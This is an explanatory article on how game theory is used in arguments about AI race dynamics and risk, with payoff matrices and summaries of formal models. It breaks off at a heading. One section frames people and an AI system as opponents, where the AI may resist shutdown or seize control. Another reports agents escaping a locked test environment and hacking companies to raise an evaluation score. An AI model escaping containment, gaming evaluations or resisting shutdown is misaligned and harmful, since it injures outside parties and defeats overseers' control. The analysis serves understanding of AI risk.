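# Game theory in arguments about advanced AI risk, and its critics

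## Games, players and payoffs in arguments about AI

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. Economists and military strategists have used it since the 1940s, and people who write about the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence borrow from it for two main arguments. In the better known one, the companies or countries building AI each have reason to hurry, even though hurrying endangers them all. In the other, people and an AI system are opponents. Critics of both arguments doubt that the models add much to the assumptions built into them.

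The race argument, that every developer would like to slow down but none will do so alone, was widespread in 2026 and usually stated in one sentence. The headline of Kim's *Everyone wants to slow AI down. Nobody wants to lead the way* nearly states it in full. At Davos in January, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would prefer a slower pace. When the interviewer told Amodei he could just slow down, he answered that "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology about as fast, according to the World Economic Forum transcript. In July, 1,224 employees of AI companies signed a letter about the "intense competitive pressure" on every company and country not to slow down unilaterally, which the blogger thezvi reprinted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. Amodei's September call to pace frontier development met the same worry, and the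 Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) listed competition, profit and the White House's wish to stay ahead of China among the obstacles.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) called this situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma", and Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* had already applied the term to the Davos remarks. But the term has an exact meaning, which may not fit here.

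### From an example to a game

In an example from Financial Express' *Who will put on the brakes first?*, OpenAI may lose its lead if it spends six more months testing the safety of its next model and competitors such as Anthropic and Google do not slow down.

Modeling this situation as a game requires players, strategies and payoffs. A player is a decision-maker, here a developer but in other models a state, a human group or an AI system. A strategy is a player's plan for what to do, which is a single choice if each player moves only once. The simplest AI race models allow two choices, race (develop at full speed) and pause (hold back). A payoff is a number that ranks how much a player wants an outcome, and often only the order matters. Payoffs reflect everything a player cares about, not just profit. If a chief executive cares about the survival of strangers, the payoff already includes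 that concern, so an altruistic player can end up in a dilemma as easily as a greedy one.

Naming the players involves a judgement. Axios groups labs and countries together, but Amodei separated them at Davos. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be between him and Hassabis, and he was "very confident that we can work out" that competition. On his account, companies could escape the trap that countries are caught in.

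In this example, two developers, A and B, face payoffs from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). Each cell lists A's payoff first.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 1 by pausing and 2 by racing. Racing is therefore a dominant strategy, meaning a choice that is best for a player whatever the others do. B faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each. This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing only its own choice. A developer that switched to pausing would drop from 2 to 1. Yet both would prefer mutual pausing, which would give them 3 each. A game is a prisoner's dilemma if defecting (here, racing) is dominant for both players but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.

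### Swapping two payoffs

Game theorists label the four payoffs with letters. R, the reward, is what each player gets if both pause, and P, the punishment, is what each gets if both race. If only one races, that player gets T, the temptation, and the one who paused gets S, the sucker's payoff. In a prisoner's dilemma, T > R > P > S.

Swapping the top two payoffs, so that R > T > P > S, gives a stag hunt. The name comes from a story about hunters who can each catch a hare alone but can bring down a stag only together.

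| Stag hunt | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| A races | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each player now does best by matching the other's choice to cooperate or defect, so it is an equilibrium for both to pause and also for both to race.

The slogan of 2026 fits this game as well as it fits the prisoner's dilemma. If everyone would prefer a general slowdown, then R > P, and if nobody will slow down alone, then P > S. The slogan doesn't settle whether T > R, meaning whether a developer would still race if all its rivals had really stopped. Hassabis came close to answering this when he was asked whether he would advocate a pause if every company and country joined. He said "I think so", according to the same Transformer article that described him as being in a prisoner's dilemma. At face value, his answer suggests a stag hunt, but it did not commit him to anything, so it is weak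 evidence of what his company would do.

Swapping the two lowest payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma gives the game of chicken, where T > R > S > P.

| Chicken | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| A races | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Mutual racing is the worst outcome for both players, so a player who is sure the other will race does better to pause. The game has two equilibria in which neither player chooses at random. In each, one player races and the other pauses, and both players would prefer to be the one racing. Threats and visible commitments therefore matter a great deal. If these payoffs are treated as quantities rather than ranks, there is also an equilibrium in which each player chooses at random, racing half the time, and both race a quarter of the time.

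Swapping the middle two payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma gives deadlock, with T > P > R > S.

| Deadlock | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

Racing is still the dominant strategy, but both players now prefer mutual racing to mutual pausing, so neither would gain from a treaty. Developers who think the danger is small and the benefits are large may see their situation this way.

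Harmony comes from the stag hunt by a swap of its bottom two payoffs: R > T > S > P.

| Harmony | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| A races | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay by a philosophy teacher, gives one argument that pausing is the dominant strategy. If even the loser's AI system could escape control and cause a catastrophe, a second project would add to the danger of the first, so staying out could be best even if the rival races.

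The same essay gives an example of how the game depends on which action one models. Suppose that building nuclear weapons costs a country 1, and that a country which alone has them can take 2 from its rival. Then T, R, P and S are 1, 0, −1 and −2, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Now suppose that both countries have the weapons and are deciding whether to fire. If both hold back, each gets 0. If one strikes while the other holds back, the attacker suffers retaliation and gets −2, and the other gets −5. If both strike, each gets −4. These payoffs make the game a stag hunt.

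The four payoffs in a symmetric game with two players and two choices can be ranked in 24 ways, which leaves 12 distinct games because the order in which the choices are listed doesn't matter. A verbal description seldom fits only one of them. In *GT-HARMBENCH*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) had a language model match entries from a repository of AI risks to six standard games. The model classed 604 of the 1,612 entries as strategic and matched each of those to about three games on average. The researchers had told the model to match inclusively, so the average partly reflects their instructions, but a reader who tries to match a newspaper article to one game will probably also find that several fit.

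### Meeting again, and doubting the other player

The matrices describe a single encounter, while developers release models repeatedly. The Estonian commentator Kristjan Port, summarised in Daily Baltic's *AI developers face a classic prisoner's dilemma* (2026), notes that parties who expect to meet again may do better by cooperating first and then matching the other side's last move. Against a rival who plays this way in the prisoner's dilemma above, racing gains 1 now (4 instead of 3) but, if the racing continues, loses 1 in every later round (2 instead of 3). If there is always a probability d of another round, the expected number of later rounds is d/(1 − d), so pausing has the higher expected payoff when d is above one half. This reasoning does not apply to a developer that expects the first superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work)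 to settle the contest for good, because that developer expects no later rounds.

The difficulty in a stag hunt is doubt about what the other player will do. If A thinks B is equally likely to pause or race, then on the numbers above pausing has an average payoff of (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5, and racing has the same average, (3 + 2)/2 = 2.5. If the payoff for pausing alone falls from 1 to 0, the average for pausing falls to 2. Racing is then risk dominant, which in a symmetric two-choice game means that it is the better choice when the other player is equally likely to do either. The order of the payoffs has not changed, and both players still prefer mutual pausing to any other outcome. But A should pause only if the probability that B pauses exceeds (P − S)/[(R − T) + (P − S)], and this threshold has risen from one half to two thirds. The order of the payoffs determines which of the five games the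 players are in, but in a stag hunt the sizes of the payoffs determine how confident each player must be that the other will pause.

### The premises of the race argument

The race argument depends on four premises: the players want to win, they can move faster by sacrificing safety, a disaster would harm all of them, and they cannot rely on any agreement.

A player who wants to win, and who can go faster by taking fewer precautions, does better by racing whether the rival pauses (T > R) or races (P > S). The risk of a common disaster makes mutual racing worse than mutual pausing (R > P), so the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Without a reliable agreement, each player chooses alone, and both race. The weakest assumption is T > R, because a developer who races alone also risks the disaster. If that risk is large enough, racing alone becomes worse than mutual pausing, and the game becomes a stag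 hunt.

How much the players want to win depends on the prize. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that a country only months behind might find itself behind permanently. If so, almost any risk short of ruin could look worth taking. Amodei's September essay estimates a smaller loss, at least from modest slowing. In a passage that the Los Angeles Times quotes, he wrote that going from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up little strategic advantage. A payoff matrix with only "race" and "pause" omits the option of slowing modestly.

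The safety-speed trade-off is the assumption that a developer can move faster by taking fewer precautions. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, who signed the July letter, wrote that competitive pressure rewards whoever will move fastest and accept the most risk. thezvi is not sure that this trade-off benefits even the developer who makes it. He thinks the labs invest far too little in safety, and that investing more would be "selfishly good for the individual labs" because he expects it to increase adoption and sales, though he offers no figures. If he is right, some neglect of safety is a misjudgement that can be explained without a dilemma.

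A shared catastrophe is a disaster that harms every player, whoever caused it. The usual example is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a powerful AI system. Micah Carroll, also of OpenAI, feared a race in which "no nation will win, and we will all lose together". Without the premise of a shared catastrophe, the players may still be competing, but their game could easily be a deadlock.

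Aschenbrenner argued that any arms control arrangement would be "extremely unstable" because each side could so easily break out of it. The letter's signatories say that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to pace development, and they ask the US government to support an international effort to build them. Financial Express notes that the United States and the Soviet Union eventually created mechanisms to limit their own race. Of the four premises, the lack of a reliable agreement seems the most open to deliberate change.

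### People and an AI system as opponents

In the second argument, one player is a developer, a government or humanity as a whole, and the other is a capable AI system. People can let the system operate, or they can restrict it, retrain it or shut it down. The system can follow its instructions or resist, in the extreme case by seizing control. If its goals conflict with theirs, each side may have a reason to move first, because the system could grow too strong for people to stop and a shutdown would end its chance of reaching its goals. The game is again a prisoner's dilemma if each side does better by moving first whatever the other does, even though both would prefer peace. It is a stag hunt if each side would keep the peace as long as it could count on the other to do the same.

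A developer and its AI system differ from rival companies in at least two ways. The developer builds the other player and can try to change its payoffs through training before the game starts. The AI system's payoffs are also less clear. A company's budgets and contracts give some evidence of its priorities, whereas assigning payoffs to an AI system assumes that it has fairly stable goals, and people disagree about whether present systems have any. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed, as Axios reported, that its agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked at least two companies in an effort to score higher on an evaluation. What the agents pursued conflicted with what their developer wanted. But a game also requires each side to take into account what the other will do, and the break-in alone does not show that this happened.

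### What people use the models for

Some writers use a game only to show that something is possible. Simple arithmetic on the prisoner's dilemma matrix proves, without any data, that players who would all rather pause can all end up racing, so a race does not show that anybody wanted one.

Explaining an event with a game also requires evidence that the players had the assumed payoffs and that other explanations do worse. The Axios article that says no lab can risk slowing down alone also reports Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, saying that the July breach forced his company to pause its model training. That pause would be puzzling if racing were always the dominant strategy. Perhaps a brief stop sets a lab back too little to count as a pause in the model, or perhaps the breach changed OpenAI's payoffs. Either adjustment is reasonable, but someone who makes one whenever an event doesn't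 fit the model is no longer testing it.

Prediction and advice are even more demanding, because the payoffs have to hold in the future and the matrix must include the options that matter. Advice also varies sharply with the game. In a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, somebody has to change the payoffs, for instance with a law that binds every developer. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* argues that in a stag hunt, a treaty strictly speaking needs no enforcement once each side is sure the other will cooperate, and the hard part is verification and assurance. In a deadlock, neither player wants the treaty.

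Critics attack the premises, the choice of game and how people use it. A writer can concede much of this criticism if the game was only meant to illustrate a possibility, but not if the writer is advising a government. The most sweeping criticism, the projection objection, is that a model's players and payoffs come from the modeller's fears or culture rather than from evidence.

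## Why competing developers might cut safety

A matrix with the choices "race" and "pause" assumes that racing benefits a developer. Several formal models instead start with a developer that can give up precautions for speed, and calculate how far competition leads it to do so. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman proposed an early model of this kind in *Racing to the Precipice*, a 2013 Oxford technical report that was published in the journal *AI & Society* in 2016. Later models mostly extend it or change one of its assumptions.

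### Capability minus safety

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest c − s builds its system first. The winner's project succeeds with probability s, whatever precautions the losers took, and otherwise causes a disaster that harms every team.

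A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own project succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's project succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the teams do not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. The number µ determines how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Dropping all precautions adds at most 1 to a team's score, so a team that does this can overtake almost any rival when µ is small, but there are many leads it cannot close when µ is large.

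Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the position of AI researchers at the time, who knew their resources but not how hard the problem was. Since all the teams are in the same position, the natural equilibrium is one where they all choose the same level of safety, s, and none would gain by changing it alone. Each of the n teams then wins with probability 1/n.

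If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by about ε/µ. Winning, rather than losing to an equally safe rival, is worth s − (1 − e)s = es, so the expected gain is εes/µ. The cost is an additional probability ε of disaster, but only if the team wins, so the expected cost is ε/n. Teams keep cutting as long as the gain exceeds the cost, and they stop when

es/µ = 1/n, which gives s = µ/(en).

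If µ is at least en, the teams choose total safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − µ/(en).

With two teams, e = 1 and µ = 1.5, the formula gives s = 0.75 and a 25% risk of disaster. Total safety is unstable because each team can gain by cutting safety slightly. If both teams choose s = 1, each wins half the time and expects a payoff of 0.5. A team that drops to 0.9 wins about 56% of the time and expects about 0.51. Its rival has the same incentive. When both reach 0.75, each again wins half the time but expects only 0.375. As in a prisoner's dilemma, both teams would prefer mutual total safety, but neither will maintain it alone.

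With five teams, safety falls to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%. A small cut in safety still raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, but the team now wins only a fifth of the time, so its own carelessness harms it less often.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

If each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', then in equilibrium a team with capability c chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams with e = 1, this is c/2. A weak team will probably lose, so its lack of precautions will probably never matter, and a small cut raises its low chance of winning by a large proportion. Stronger teams have more to lose from a disaster, but they also have to stay ahead of weaker teams that have cut their precautions. With µ = 1.5, even the strongest possible team chooses 0.75, the same level every team chose when none knew any team's capability, including its own.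 The winner's capability averages 1, so its safety averages 0.5 and the risk of disaster is 50%.

If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the strongest team's lead ∆ over the second strongest. To overtake a leader whose safety is s, the runner-up has to choose a safety level below s − ∆. Its expected payoff is almost s − ∆ if it overtakes and (1 − e)s if it lets the leader win. Overtaking is worthwhile only if s is greater than ∆/e, so the leader chooses ∆/e, or total safety if its lead is large enough. At e = 1, a leader that is 0.2 ahead chooses s = 0.2 and runs an 80% risk of disaster. With two teams and µ = 1.5, the lead averages 0.5 and the overall risk is about 52%. The risk is slightly above 50% because a lead of more than 1 cannot raise safety any further.

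The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for four cases.

| Teams | Enmity e | µ | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 1 | 1.5 | 70% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 1 | 3 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |

In this model, having no information is never riskier than having private or public information. Whether public information is riskier than private information depends on the other parameters. When µ = 3, the risk is twice as high under public information. Under private information, the winner is reckless only if it is weak, which requires every team to be weak. Under public information, the winner is reckless if the second team is close behind, which remains fairly common as µ grows. But with less enmity, public information can be slightly safer than private information,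 as the last row shows.

That row also shows that the result depends heavily on enmity. When e = 1, teams consider a rival's safe success as bad as a catastrophe, which is an extreme assumption for two companies in the same city. Halving e removes the risk entirely if the teams know nothing, and removes a good part of it in the other two conditions.

More teams mean more risk under no information and under public information, unless the risk is zero anyway. Under private information, more teams can lower the risk. With e = 1 and µ = 10, going from two teams to five lowers it from about 1.3% to 0.5%, because five teams are unlikely to all be weak. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that rivals should merge or run joint projects where possible. They also suggested that teams might keep their progress secret in some circumstances, but warned that secrecy can get in the way of trust.

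### Adding luck

The suggestion about secrecy depends on the rule that the highest score wins for certain. Under that rule, two teams that know they are nearly level can each hope to win by a hair, so they cut their precautions almost to nothing. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, changed the rule so that the better score only makes winning more likely. If d is a state's lead in score over its one rival, it wins with probability

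1/[1 + exp(−md)],

where m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 wins about 52% of the time if m = 1, 65% if m = 6 and 99% if m = 50. As m grows without limit, the model turns back into that of Armstrong and colleagues.

Luck makes races safer in most cases because cutting corners does less to improve a competitor's chance of winning. It also affects whether public information makes a race riskier than private information does. For µ = 1.44 and an enmity of 0.9, Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public information is riskier only if m is above about 6. With public information, states compete less if they discover they are far apart but harder if they discover they are close. At lower values of m, luck plays a larger part, so even close rivals have less reason to be reckless, and the first effect outweighs the second.

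A government that wants to know whether AI developers should disclose their progress would first need to know how decisive the race is, which nobody can measure directly. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect decisiveness to be low when researchers are still searching for an approach that works and high when a new technology is an iteration of an existing one. If they are right, a race becomes more dangerous as it becomes clearer which approach works.

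Four historical cases illustrate the model, one for each combination of a small or large gap with private or public information. In the late 1950s, for example, the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rapidly built up its own force. By 1961, when the United States learned of the mistake, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. But the missile counts don't show whether anyone skipped precautions, and with one case for each combination, the history can only illustrate the theory.

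Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner's precautions matter. If the loser can also cause a disaster, the race becomes more dangerous, and the danger grows with the loser's share of the responsibility. Safety is then partly a public good, so each side has some reason to leave taking precautions to the other.

### Developers that copy success

The models above assume that developers work out an equilibrium. Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, assume only that developers tend to copy whoever is doing well. Their model simulates a population of developers who race in pairs. A safe developer pays for precautions and completes one step of the race per round. An unsafe developer skips them and moves v times as fast. The two share a small market income in every round, and whoever finishes first receives a large prize, which they split if they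 tie. An unsafe developer has a probability p of suffering a setback that wipes out everything it has gained. Developers can also play safe in the first round and then repeat whatever their opponent did in the previous round.

Sometimes a developer compares its payoff with another's and is more likely to switch to the other's strategy if the other is doing better. Occasionally one tries a strategy at random. Han and colleagues calculate how much time the population spends using each strategy in the long run.

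Suppose the prize in a short race is worth 100 per round, v is 1.5 and p is 0.6, ignoring the small market income. Two safe developers split the prize and get 50 each. Two unsafe developers finish sooner, which raises the prize to 150 per round, or 75 each, but each has only a 40% chance of keeping its share, so its expected payoff is 30. An unsafe developer racing a safe one takes the whole 150 with the same 40% chance of keeping it, so its expected payoff is 60, and the safe one gets almost nothing. In the notation of the matrices, T = 60, R = 50, P = 30 and S = 0, which is a prisoner's dilemma.

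Two thresholds determine what happens as the risk changes. Developers do better if all are safe than if all are unsafe when

p > 1 − 1/v,

which is 0.33 for v = 1.5. But imitation favors the safe strategy only when

p > 1 − 1/(3v),

which is 0.78. Han and colleagues call the range between the two the dilemma zone, because unsafe development spreads there although the developers would be better off if all were safe. Above 0.78 the danger is so great that safety spreads without help. Below 0.33 the gain in speed outweighs the risk, and unsafe development is better even for the developers as a group.

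The second threshold is a test of risk dominance. Safety passes it if R + S is greater than T + P, which here means 50 is greater than 225(1 − p). The dilemma zone therefore contains two different games. Up to a risk of about 0.67, an unsafe developer gains by exploiting a safe one, as in the example. Between 0.67 and 0.78, it no longer gains from this. At p = 0.7, the payoffs are R = 50, T = 45, P = 22.5 and S = 0. This is a stag hunt, in which unsafe development spreads only because it is risk dominant.

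Copying the opponent's last move does not shift either threshold in a short race. With more than two racers, the dilemma zone grows and the region where safety spreads without help disappears, because one unsafe developer is enough to win. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) later had people play a version of the race in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*.

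In a long race, the prize is spread over so many rounds that market income matters more. Safe developers and those that copy their opponent's last move then tend to dominate. Han and colleagues conclude that regulators of a long race should encourage risk-taking when the danger is low. That advice depends on defining welfare as the developers' average payoff. In their basic model, a setback hurts only the developer that took the risk, and in the extended version, the racers share it. Neither version includes harm to anyone outside the race, so the advice doesn't apply to a technology that could injure the public.

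### More firms, or more money

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, each additional team brings its own capability. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead models a fixed pool of resources split among more firms. The firms are racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can do a wide range of cognitive tasks at least as well as people, and each divides its resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, each spends a larger share on speed, even though the industry has no more resources in total. AGI then arrives sooner and is more likely to cause catastrophe.

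The model also has a critical number of firms above which the expected value of achieving AGI turns from positive to negative for a firm, yet the firms keep racing. This can be rational. As an invented example, suppose a firm expects a payoff of −2 if it reaches AGI first, after weighing the profits against the danger, and −5 if a rival does. It would prefer that nobody got there, but if it can't stop the others, staying out only makes the −5 more likely. Dziuda says in an account of the research published by UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, that such firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

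This is the account's explanation for why executives who warn of catastrophe build the technology anyway. The model shows that warning and building are consistent, but not that these payoffs motivate the executives. Someone who thought the danger was real but manageable, or who simply wanted the prize very much, could behave the same way.

In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. They also make it safer if the number of firms is below the critical number, because firms spend some of the extra resources on precautions, but more dangerous if it is above. A limit on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe in an industry with few firms. The researchers see more promise in consolidation, a cautious public project and credible commitments to go slowly, since a firm that makes such a commitment can lead the others to slow down as well.

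Competing developers have reason to hurry both because they gain from being first and because part of the damage falls on others. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate these two reasons. Each lab in the model chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its systems more capable, while its safety effort stays fixed. Moving faster is still dangerous, because safety research has less time to produce results before the systems become powerful. In the baseline, three racing labs go from automated coding to systems better than any human scientist in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. A common rule that maximizes the labs' joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and lower the probability to about 4%.

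Over 90% of the difference in risk disappears if Gan removes the contest for the prize first. The contest accounts for less if he removes the other motive first, and its share averages 65% over the two orders. That average falls to 44% if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. Gan presents the numbers as a scenario rather than an estimate. The contest's share calls for particular caution because he set the contest's strength so that racing labs would put half of their computing power into research. The discount rate and the shared danger could not account for that much haste, so the contest had to account for the rest.

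In Gan's model, if every lab publishes all its findings immediately, no lab has a lead and they all slow down to the pace of the common rule. The result about information in Armstrong and colleagues seems to be the opposite, but their model describes a different kind of openness, in which teams learn each other's capabilities and still have leads to defend. Real publication is late and incomplete, as Gan notes, so it may slow labs much less.

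### One prize and one decision

All of these models include a large reward for being first. Han and colleagues show that the pressure to be unsafe mostly fades when the reward is small compared with ordinary income. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two countries and makes the size of the reward a variable, ranging from no winner's advantage to winner-takes-all. This seems the better approach, because a race to build a slightly better chatbot should not have the same payoffs as a race for permanent military supremacy.

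These models also simplify the timing of decisions. The teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose their level of safety once, and the labs in Gan's model keep the same research share throughout. A real developer could take few precautions while its systems are weak and many more once they begin to look dangerous. If so, carelessness early in a race would be weak evidence of carelessness at the end. Or a developer that had been careful for years might drop its precautions on learning that a rival was weeks from finishing. We can't determine which is more likely from a model with a single decision.

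Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every team has the same enmity, e, toward every other, so their model cannot represent a company that would tolerate a domestic rival's success but not a foreign government's. The prediction changes when the players are unequal in strength. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models a leading state and a laggard. In that model, a laggard facing a moderately adversarial leader does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. The general claim that the side behind will gamble therefore requires high hostility.

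### When safety helps the product

The argument depends most on the assumption that safety slows development. Armstrong and colleagues subtract every unit of safety from a team's score, and *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats safety as "a tax on capability". The objection, which thezvi raised about the labs' spending, is that safety can help a product succeed, since customers want a system that follows instructions and does not damage their business.

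Han and colleagues allow for this to some extent. In each round, users may find out about unsafe development with some probability and refuse the product, so the developer earns nothing that round. In a long race, this can reverse the incentives. In their numbers, the market is worth 4 per round, precautions cost 1, and unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast. Suppose the risk of a setback is 0.4. If users never find out, an unsafe developer facing a safe one averages 1.44 per round, while two safe developers get 1 each. If users find out half the time, the unsafe developer's average falls to 0.72 and safety becomes the dominant strategy. In a short race, discovery hardly matters, because the final prize is much larger than the market and an unsafe developer in the model can still collect it.

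Defenders of the race models can reply that they never disputed that every developer will take profitable precautions, and that competition threatens only the rest. This is a good reply, but defenders who make it concede that the size of the problem depends on how much precaution is profitable.

Customer demand for safety can lower the risk of disaster in a modified version of the model by Armstrong and colleagues. With e = 1, µ = 1.5 and no information, the original model gives a risk of 25% for two teams and 70% for five. If going below a safety level of 0.8 brings no additional speed, because customers would reject the result, teams stop at 0.8 whether there are two or five of them, and the risk is 20%. If customers insist only on 0.5, the risk for five teams falls to 50%, while the risk for two stays at 25% because they were already choosing more safety than that.

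Customers can probably enforce a good deal of everyday reliability. They are less able to judge a small chance that a system escapes human control, and the market is poor at punishing a shared catastrophe because careful firms suffer from it too. A developer that prevents its own disaster is still exposed to disasters caused by others, and its precautions may have lost it time. These models assume how much time is lost, although that is an empirical question.

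## Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

Most models of safety and speed assume that every side is racing. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if a developer or a state would still race against a rival that had stopped, and it may be a stag hunt if they would not.

### The case that racing is dominant

Aschenbrenner made a well-known case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He compares superintelligence to the technology that decided the Gulf War, when a US-led coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours. He argues that automated researchers could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years might be as decisive as the coalition's, and a lead of months could be enough if progress were very fast. He thinks the leader could destroy a rival's nuclear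 forces before the rival could use them.

Aschenbrenner bases his view that a treaty would be unstable on a comparison with nuclear weapons. When the United States and the Soviet Union cut their arsenals in the 1980s, each kept thousands of weapons, so neither would have gained much by secretly building more. A world without any nuclear weapons would be less stable, because a country that secretly built some could overpower the rest. Aschenbrenner thinks an agreement to stop short of superintelligence resembles that world, because a secret crash program is too tempting if a few months' lead is decisive.

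The 2026 post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* also includes Hunter Ash's argument that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, but that for people who fear superintelligence, building it and firing it are the same act. A country that keeps its promise not to build it therefore has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is "well north of 50%". Robin Young's *Who's Driving?* (2025) makes the more cautious claim that AGI development may become a prisoner's dilemma if nobody intervenes.

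Arguments of this kind tend to conflate the claim that pausing alone is worse than racing alongside the rival (P > S) with the claim that racing alone is better than a mutual pause (T > R). *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* reports that the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, answered a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence by pointing to Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion and warning that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. This argument supports only P > S, which is also true in a stag hunt. Aschenbrenner makes both claims, citing the incentive to break out of a treaty and the fear that others will. But he also believes that a tight race would leave no margin for safety, so he can't treat the prize from racing alone as free of risk, and T > R holds only if that risk is small enough.

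### How much risk makes a stag hunt

The August 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* calculates how small. Two players each choose whether to build superintelligence. If neither builds it, nothing happens and both get 0. Otherwise, the winner loses control with probability q, which costs both players D. If the winner keeps control, it gains W and the loser loses W. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so the possible gain and loss average out. The four payoffs are:

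R = 0

T = (1 − q)W − qD

P = −qD

S = −(1 − q)W − qD

As long as q is between 0 and 1, R is greater than P and P is greater than S. Only the comparison of T with R is in doubt. T falls below 0, making the game a stag hunt, when

q > W/(W + D).

If loss of control is nine times as bad as winning is good (W = 1 and D = 9), the threshold is 10%.

| Outcome for the player | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|
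| Races alone (T) | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both pause (R) | 0 | 0 |
| Both race (P) | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Pauses alone (S) | −1.40 | −2.60 |
| Game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

Ash's figure of 50% is correct only if D equals W. The essay describes a ratio of D to W of nine as conservative, because loss of control probably means extinction. It also describes a ratio of 99 as plausible, which would lower the threshold to 1%. But an elderly leader who expected superintelligence to cure aging might value winning almost as much as he feared catastrophe.

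The essay also argues that the heads of AI companies take the danger seriously enough for an agreement to be possible. It reports that Amodei and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10% or more, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero" and Hassabis that it is probably "non-negligible". At a ratio of nine, 10% is exactly the threshold, and the other two statements are too vague to compare with it. The argument therefore works only if the ratio is higher for at least some of these people, and none has published one.

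The harm a player would suffer from losing does not affect the threshold. A player can lose only if the rival builds, so this harm appears in P and S but not in T or R. The essay uses this point to answer Ash, who worries mainly about a rival's victory. If the harm from losing is smaller than the gain from winning, however, both players prefer mutual racing to mutual pausing when the risk is very low, and the game is a deadlock.

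### Why a stag hunt can still end in a race

The essay stops at the 10% threshold, but its payoffs also imply a higher one, above which pausing is risk dominant. The test for this, R + S > T + P, becomes qD > 2(1 − q)W, or

q > 2W/(2W + D).

For W = 1 and D = 9, this is 2/11, or about 18%.

| D/W | Stag hunt above | Pausing risk dominant above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 9 | 10% | 18% |
| 99 | 1% | 2% |

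When q is between 10% and 18%, both players prefer pausing together to any other outcome, yet a player with no idea what the other will do should race. A player should pause only if it thinks the rival's probability of pausing is above (1 − q)W/(qD). This threshold is 90% when q is 11%, 63% when q is 15% and 44% when q is 20%. Mutual racing remains an equilibrium however high the risk. Even at q = 90%, a player that is sure the rival will race gets −8.1 by racing and −8.2 by pausing.

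The severity of defeat does matter here. Suppose defeat means permanent subjection, so the loser loses 5 instead of 1. The game still becomes a stag hunt at 10%, but pausing is risk dominant only above 31%. At q = 20%, the confidence a player needs in its rival rises from 44% to 71%. Ash and Aschenbrenner are therefore right that fear of a rival's victory makes a pause harder to reach, even if it does not make racing dominant. If a rival could cheat in secret, as Aschenbrenner expects, that confidence would be hard to justify without inspection.

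### When the catastrophe cancels out

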